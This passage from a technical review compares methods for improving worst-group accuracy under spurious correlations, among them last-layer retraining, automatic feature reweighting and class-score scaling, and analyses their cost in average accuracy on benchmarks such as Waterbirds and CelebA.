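Both sets show clear gains on CelebA and CivilComments and a loss on MultiNLI. Whether there was any gain on Waterbirds depends on which set is right. A gain from a 5% split would be surprising, since 5% of the Waterbirds training set is about 240 pictures, of which about three show waterbirds on land.

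Retraining the last layer helped only when it used examples that the network had not already fitted. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained it on the full training set with equal classes, worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of the original on every benchmark. The held-out examples had the same unequal groups as the rest of the data, and the researchers could not explain why retraining on them helped.

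Hill and colleagues, including two of the three original researchers, later gave a more mundane explanation. The networks in the comparison had used class upsampling, which collapses on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer repaired damage that a better choice of class balancing would have avoided. On CivilComments, the upsampled network did slightly worse than one trained without balancing (60.2% against 63.8%).

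To test this, Hill and colleagues trained networks with subsampling, upsampling, upweighting or no class balancing, then retrained the last layer of each in the same four ways. The networks they did not retrain were trained on all the data, including the part set aside for retraining the others. With no class balancing at either stage, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original. This agrees with their controlled experiment on group ratios.

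The one real strength of class-balanced retraining was that it brought worst-group accuracy up to that of the best class-balanced network, even when it started from one of the worst. On CelebA, for example, a network trained with upweighting had very low worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer with equal classes raised it to the level of a network trained with subsampling. Refitting one layer on fixed features avoids the instability that ruins long training runs.

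Results from the two earlier studies fit this account. The 73% to 74% on CelebA, which had seemed like a gain with no downside, is close to the 74.1% that LaBonte and colleagues later got by training a whole network with class subsampling. On CivilComments, the 78% to 81% compares with 77.6% for their mixture method. The match is only rough because the networks were different.

In three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, retraining beat every network trained in a single stage by at least one standard deviation, which is more than the explanation predicts. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the retraining set may have mattered. Chance is at least as likely, since they tried 16 combinations on each of four datasets with three runs apiece.

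Despite the dispute, a weaker form of the practical advice still holds. Holding out data for class-balanced retraining works about as well as well-chosen class balancing, and it doesn't require knowing which method suits the dataset. It is a poor choice when the first stage needs all the data. LaBonte and colleagues think this is why it failed on MultiNLI, the only benchmark where adding more data of the same kind noticeably improved standard training.

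### Using the network's own mistakes

Class balancing treats every example in a class alike. A network's predictions contain more information, because a network that relies on a spurious feature tends to give low probabilities to the correct class for minority examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use these probabilities to bring the groups closer to balance without labelling them:

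1. Train the whole network by standard training on a random 80% of the training set.
2. For each example i in the other 20%, record $\hat p_i$, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
3. Give each of these examples a weight that increases as $\hat p_i$ falls.
4. Refit the last layer on the weighted examples, starting from its existing weights.

The weight of example i is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

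where $\beta_y$ is 1 divided by the number of examples of class y in the 20%. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour mistakes. At γ = 0 the exponential disappears, and what remains is ordinary class upweighting. At γ = 4, an example with a probability of 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one of the same class with a probability of 0.95.

The refit minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\,\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_2^2,$$

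where φ stands for the new last-layer weights and $\hat\phi$ for the old ones. The second term keeps the layer from moving too far to fit a few heavily weighted examples.

On Waterbirds, the weights nearly equalized the groups. At γ = 4.4, each group had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, whereas class balancing alone would give each minority group about 2.5%. Hill and colleagues therefore count automatic feature reweighting, like class-balanced retraining, as *implicit group balancing*, which works by making the groups more equal without group labels.

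The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The CivilComments results use the 16-group version of the dataset. In the last dataset, the task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the spurious feature is which of two collections an image came from. Most of the figures for standard training and DFR come from earlier papers.

| Dataset | Standard training | Automatic feature reweighting | DFR |
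|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 | 56.0 | 59.8 |

Automatic feature reweighting came within four points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA, but it used group labels to choose γ, λ and when to stop the refit. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as robust to these choices, and it usually beat standard training with fixed settings. But the best γ varied between datasets. With no penalty and a fixed 100 steps, raising γ from 2 to 8 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.2% to 84.1% and reduced it on CelebA from 81.1% to 61.0%.

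### Why the weights fall short on CelebA

On CelebA, no value of γ brought the groups close to balance. At γ = 0, blond men had too little weight to affect the fit much, and at γ = 4, blond women had so much weight that accuracy on non-blond women dropped. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to give every group the same total weight, the same refit reached about 86%, four points more than with the method's own weights.

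Blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1, and the network also makes mistakes on the women. If it misclassifies half of the blond men and more than about 3% of the blond women, most of its mistakes on blond people are on women. Raising the weight of all these mistakes then adds more weight to the women than to the men.

A different formula for the weights would not necessarily help. Any rule that uses only the class and the predicted probability gives the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman with the same probability. If blond women outnumber blond men at every probability, the women's total weight is larger under any such rule.

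Qiu and colleagues tested this limit by training a small neural network to balance the groups as well as possible, using only the class and the first network's predictions. The rule it learned also failed to equalize the groups on CelebA. It was close to the exponential formula, which suggests that the formula is about as good as such a rule can be. This evidence comes from one dataset and one trained network, but it agrees with the counting argument.

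Methods that use other sources of information can do better. Qiu and colleagues point to Correct-N-Contrast, which trains a second network to give similar features to same-class examples on which the first network's predictions differ. It reached 88.8% on CelebA, about the same as DFR, using group labels only for tuning. But it took more than six times as long as standard training on average, while automatic feature reweighting added about 6% to the training time.

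### When group labels still help

Group labels improve accuracy when a group remains rare after class balancing. In last-layer retraining, they added 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI, where the classes start out equal in size. On CivilComments the gain was 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Hill and colleagues also compared DFR with whole networks trained on class-balanced data, and found that explicit group balancing consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

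When only a few examples have labels, the labels may be more useful for choosing settings than for fitting the last layer. Qiu and colleagues compared DFR, which fitted the last layer on small fractions of the validation set, with automatic feature reweighting, which used the same examples only for tuning. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about five pictures, automatic feature reweighting achieved nearly its full improvement, while DFR did worse than standard training. Automatic feature reweighting clearly outperformed DFR on three of four datasets when labels were scarce, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew.

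Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on whole networks. Class upsampling had a mean worst-group accuracy of 76.2% when they used group labels only to choose its settings. Group subsampling, which uses group labels for the entire training set, averaged 68.4% when they chose its settings by average accuracy.

A small labelled sample can also show whether labelling more is worthwhile. Among 300 randomly chosen blond people in CelebA, about 17 would be men. That is too few to fit a last layer well, but enough to show that blond men would make up only about 3% of the data after class balancing. In CivilComments, 300 toxic comments would include about 125 that mention no identity, and a similar sample of non-toxic comments would include about 114 that mention one. These counts would indicate that class balancing alone will make the groups nearly equal.

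## What balancing costs in average accuracy

Group balancing usually lowers average accuracy because it makes a classifier less accurate on the common groups that dominate the average. Kirichenko and colleagues report the following averages in percent, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. One column shows the version of DFR that refits the last layer on reused training examples.

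| Benchmark | Standard training | DFR | Change | DFR on reused training data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 94.2 | −3.9 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 91.3 | −4.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.7 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 87.2 | −4.9 | 92.0 | 88.9 |

Across eight ways of training the first stage on Waterbirds, DFR lowered average accuracy by 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the network that stage produced.

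The CelebA figure is somewhat uncertain because three of the paper's tables give DFR an average accuracy of 91.3%, while a fourth gives 89.6% with the same worst-group accuracy. A different averaging rule probably doesn't explain the difference, because the fourth table matches the others on standard training and on Waterbirds. DFR averaged 90.8% to 91.8% on networks trained with three other settings, so 91.3% is more plausible. If 89.6% were correct, balancing would lower average accuracy by 5.7 points instead of 4.0.

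### Which groups lose

The change in average accuracy is the weighted sum of the changes in the groups:

$$\Delta\,\text{average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set. Their gain of 41.4 points therefore adds only about 0.35 points to the average. Since the average fell by 4.0 points, the other groups together must have cost it 4.35 points, which means that they lost about 4.4 points each on average. (Blond men may no longer be the worst group after DFR. Their gain would then be larger, but even a perfect score would add only 0.45 points.)

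In 10,000 pictures with the same mix as the training set, DFR would correct about 35 errors on the 85 blond men and add about 435 errors on everyone else. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error matters. If every group counted equally and the other three each lost 4.4 points, average accuracy would rise by about 7 points. With pictures weighted equally, DFR would raise average accuracy if blond men made up more than about 10% of the data and the other groups kept their relative sizes.

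Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured both averages for whole networks trained on CelebA. Group subsampling lowered the ordinary average from 95.5% to 91.9% but raised the equally weighted average from 77.7% to 90.4%. If both non-blond groups lost the same amount, these figures imply that accuracy rose by roughly 10 points on blond women and fell by roughly 6 on non-blond people. Much of the drop in the ordinary average on CelebA thus comes from removing the classifier's bias towards the larger class, a bias that raises this average because 85% of the people are non-blond.

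On Waterbirds, whether average accuracy rises or falls can depend on how the average is weighted. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained one network in the standard way and another with the four groups sampled equally often. The second network had a higher plain average over the test pictures, because half of each class in the test set is on the unusual background. The other two rows below weight the same group accuracies differently.

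| Averaging rule | Standard training | Group-balanced sampling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set shares | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.7 |
| Plain mean over test pictures | 85.8 | 92.3 | +6.5 |
| All groups equal | 82.1 | 91.1 | +9.0 |

In this single run, landbirds on land lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but they make up 73% of the training set, so they alone lowered the training-weighted average by 2.1 points. The two minority groups gained 11.9 and 28.5 points, but they are so small that together they raised the average by only 0.8 points.

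Papers still use both averaging conventions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights groups by their shares of the training data. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), standard training averages only 84.1% on Waterbirds, which is close to Kumar's plain mean. The gap between that figure and the 98.1% in the first table reflects the difference in averaging rules as much as any difference between the networks.

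### Giving up a useful feature

The background is a poor guide to unusual pictures, but it helps on the other 95%. A simple model shows how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring it, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that the bird provides a score x. The score follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean μ for waterbirds or −μ for landbirds. The background s is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the class with probability p. The log-odds that the picture shows a waterbird are then

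$$2\mu x + s\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The classifier with the highest average accuracy predicts "waterbird" when this sum is positive. Balancing the groups sets p to 0.5, which removes the second term. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, the accuracies are

$$\underbrace{\Phi(\mu+t)}_{\text{usual background}},\qquad \underbrace{\Phi(\mu-t)}_{\text{unusual background}},\qquad t=\frac{1}{2\mu}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

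and balancing changes both to Φ(μ).

Setting μ to 1.57 gives the balanced classifier an accuracy of 94.2%, the average that DFR reached on Waterbirds. With p = 0.95, the model then predicts that a classifier using the background will score 99.4% on usual pictures, 73.7% on unusual ones and 98.1% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.9% on unusual pictures and 98.1% on average. The close match is partly luck, because the real classes are unequal, but it shows that no longer using the background could account for the entire loss in average accuracy on Waterbirds, even without a shortage of data.

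The model also shows that the last few points of worst-group accuracy require the largest loss in average accuracy per point gained. Reducing the background's weight to 30% of its original value raises accuracy on unusual pictures from 73.7% to 90.2% and lowers average accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing the remaining weight adds only 4.0 points on unusual pictures and lowers average accuracy by another 2.3. Average accuracy is highest when the classifier makes full use of the background, so the first reductions in the background's weight lower it only slightly.

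This may explain why DFR on reused training data seems to improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with little loss in average accuracy, reaching 90.2% and 97.0% respectively. The refitted layer probably still relies on the background to some extent. On CivilComments, the same version kept almost all its average accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 points, so it had hardly corrected the classifier.

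Average accuracy falls less when a model stops relying on a feature that is seldom informative. Negation words are such a feature in MultiNLI, where they appear in only 7% of sentence pairs, and DFR lowered average accuracy on that dataset by 0.7 points.

The loss in average accuracy can also be large when data are plentiful. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of their ImageNet classifier on 1.2 million images with altered textures, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. This may be partly because the new layer had never been fitted to ordinary photographs. When they fitted the layer to both kinds of image, accuracy was 74.5%, and the classifier still relied on shape 30.6% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the original.

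### Fitting on less data

Seo and Han trained whole networks with group reweighting, which balances the groups while keeping every example, and with group subsampling, which balances them by discarding examples. On Waterbirds, the two methods had almost the same worst-group accuracy (86.1% and 86.5%), but average accuracy was 95.1% with reweighting and only 87.3% with subsampling, compared with 97.2% for standard training. Balancing thus lowered average accuracy by about 2 points, and discarding data lowered it by about 8 more. Seo and Han attribute the gap between the two methods to the 95% of training images that subsampling dropped.

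On CelebA, average accuracy was 92.9% with reweighting and 91.9% with subsampling, compared with 95.5% for standard training. Subsampling removes a larger share of the data there but leaves about 25 times as many pictures, so the number of pictures left appears to matter more than the share removed.

DFR should lose less average accuracy from discarding data, because its feature extractor learns from the whole training set. Its average of 94.2% on Waterbirds is well above the 87.3% for a whole network trained on balanced data, although the experiments used different networks. No experiment has split DFR's own loss of average accuracy in the same way. That would require refitting the last layer on balanced sets of several sizes and measuring average accuracy each time.

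### Evidence that the cost is small

Hill and colleagues retrained last layers at group ratios from 0.05 to 1.0 and found that average accuracy was "remarkably stable" and generally similar to that of standard training. Whole networks trained on subsampled data had lower average accuracy, which they attribute to a lack of data. Their whole-network results agree with Seo and Han's, but their last-layer results seem to conflict with DFR's losses of 4 to 5 points on three benchmarks.

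The experiment's design explains part of the conflict. Every ratio had equal classes and the same amount of data, so comparing a ratio of 0.05 with a ratio of 1.0 leaves out the accuracy lost by equalizing the classes and by having fewer examples. DFR's published losses include both, because Kirichenko and colleagues started from networks trained on the natural mix.

Hill and colleagues do not specify their averaging rule, which could hide a loss on Waterbirds, as Kumar's figures show. The rule matters much less on the other three benchmarks, where the test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. The source of the retraining data is a possible explanation only for Waterbirds, where Hill and colleagues retrained on part of the training set instead of the validation set.

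The papers also differ in regularization: DFR used an L1 penalty tuned only for worst-group accuracy, while Hill and colleagues used no penalty. DFR's penalty may have removed features that were useful to the majority, but neither paper reports average accuracy both with and without a penalty. The penalty cannot be the only cause of the losses, because the whole networks of Seo and Han also lost average accuracy and had no L1 penalty on the last layer.

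The word "stable" may also reflect the comparison with worst-group accuracies, which vary so much more that a change of 4 points in the average can look small. Hill and colleagues show the averages only in plots, but their correlations suggest that the averages did move. As the group ratio of the training set changed, the average accuracy of retrained and standard networks rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.97 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, the correlations ranged from −0.71 to 0.46, with no consistent pattern. Correlations do not measure the size of a change, so without the numbers behind the plots, a loss of a few points remains possible.

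### Results from 2025

Other recent papers that report both worst-group and average accuracy usually find that average accuracy falls by several points. The table gives the change from standard training in percentage points, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. It leaves out Waterbirds because of the conflicting averaging rules.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
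|---|---|---|---|
| DFR (2022) | +41.4 / −4.0 | +8.8 / −0.7 | +14.5 / −4.9 |
| Feature correction without group labels, Li and colleagues | +37.1 / −6.9 | +5.0 / −1.7 | +22.5 / −5.2 |
| Resampling | +24.8 / −3.1 | +5.5 / −3.7 | +9.6 / −3.2 |
| Embedding regularization | +28.8 / −2.4 | +10.0 / −0.5 | +10.3 / −3.7 |

The last two rows are from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, whose baselines for these datasets come from earlier papers. The paper's own method trains the whole network with a penalty for relying on differences between groups of the same class. The paper lists resampling as a remedy for class imbalance, but resampling also changed the results on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal, so the resampling probably balanced the groups.

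The regularization method improved worst-group accuracy more than resampling on all three datasets and lost less average accuracy on two of them, so some of the loss from balancing can be avoided. But every method in the table lost at least 2.4 points of average accuracy on CelebA and 3.2 on CivilComments, the two datasets with very unequal classes.

The drop in average accuracy can be larger in medical data. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the method of Li and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% and lowered the average from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy slightly more, to 74.5%, but lowered the average further, to 78.9%.

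When a classifier already does well on every group, correcting it can lower average accuracy by more than it raises worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues also swapped the roles of gender and hair colour in CelebA, so that the network had to predict gender. Standard training already reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group. Their method raised that by 1.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points.

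### Scaling the class scores

Retraining may be unnecessary if the main problem is a bias towards the larger class. Seo and Han leave the trained network unchanged and multiply its score for each class by a fixed factor:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c\; s_c\,p_c(x).$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the score for class c, such as a predicted probability, and $s_c$ is the factor. In CelebA, a factor of 4 for "blond" means the classifier predicts "blond" whenever its probability exceeds 20% instead of 50%.

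For two classes, Seo and Han try 401 factors, from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$. Each factor gives an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy, and these pairs trace a curve. They choose the factor with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data and apply it to the test set. The search takes a few seconds, but it needs group labels for the validation data.

A more flexible version sorts the validation examples into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate factors for each cluster. Each test example gets the factors of its cluster. The table gives worst-group and average accuracy in percent, with the factors chosen for the worst group.

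| Method | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5 | 95.5 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| Standard training, scaled | 82.1 | 92.2 | 81.6 | 97.2 |
| Standard training, scaled by cluster | 87.2 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Group subsampling | 87.8 | 91.9 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Group reweighting | 88.6 | 92.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 |

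On CelebA, a single scaling factor produced 47.6 of the 53.3 points that group subsampling gained on the worst group, at about the same average accuracy. Nearly 90% of the gain was therefore available by moving along the standard network's trade-off curve between average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, scaling achieved only about half the gain, though without lowering average accuracy. As with class balancing, a factor that raises accuracy for waterbirds on land lowers it for landbirds on water.

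Scaling by cluster can treat the two backgrounds differently, which probably explains its better result on Waterbirds. Seo and Han tested this idea on CelebA by training a second classifier to predict gender and using separate scaling factors for men and women. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% and average accuracy was 93.1%, about the same as Group DRO. When they trained the gender classifier on only 0.1% of the training set, about 160 faces, these fell to 88.4% and 92.4%.

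In the Gaussian model, balancing the groups removes the term $s\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the log-odds, and setting a separate threshold for each background has exactly the same effect, which may explain why scaling works. Seo and Han suspect that many methods for group robustness likewise adjust predictions without learning less biased features. DFR leaves the features unchanged by design, so this is not a criticism of it. Their comparison does not include DFR, so it does not show how much of DFR's gain could be reproduced by scaling on the same network.

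### Comparing whole curves

A method can look better than another simply because it sits at a different point on a similar curve. Seo and Han therefore compare methods by *robust coverage*, which summarizes the whole curve:

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_{s}\,\{\,\text{worst-group accuracy}(s) \;:\; \text{average accuracy}(s)\ge a\,\}\;da.$$

Coverage is the best worst-group accuracy that any factor can achieve while keeping average accuracy at or above a minimum a, averaged over all values of a. On CelebA, coverage was 83.0% for standard training, 83.6% for group subsampling, 86.9% for group reweighting and 87.3% for Group DRO. On Waterbirds, it was 76.1%, 80.6%, 83.7% and 83.4%, in the same order. Subsampling barely improved coverage on CelebA, while reweighting and Group DRO, which keep all the data, improved it more than subsampling did on both datasets.

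This summary gives little weight to the part of the curve that matters most in practice. On CelebA, a minimum average accuracy below about 90% excludes almost none of the useful scaling factors, so most of the integral repeats the best worst-group accuracy on the curve. Individual points are more informative. When Seo and Han scaled the subsampled CelebA network for the highest average accuracy, it reached 93.9% on average and 67.8% on the worst group. A network trained with class reweighting did better on both without scaling, at 94.2% and 70.6%. Group subsampling was therefore useful only if a lower average was acceptable.

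On Waterbirds, scaling did not recover the accuracy lost through subsampling. With scaling factors chosen for the highest average accuracy, the subsampled network reached 91.3% on average and 74.0% on the worst group. The standard network did better on both without scaling. Changing the factors can correct a bias towards one class, but the network still lacks what it would have learned from the discarded images.

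How well scaling works also depends on the size of the smallest group, because the factors must be chosen using labelled examples. With 10% of the CelebA validation set, a single factor still gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, and scaling by cluster gave 84.4%. With 1%, which would contain about two blond men, the single factor gave 79.2% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and scaling by cluster fell to 60.4%. A single factor is safer when labelled minority examples are that scarce, but its result still depends largely on chance.
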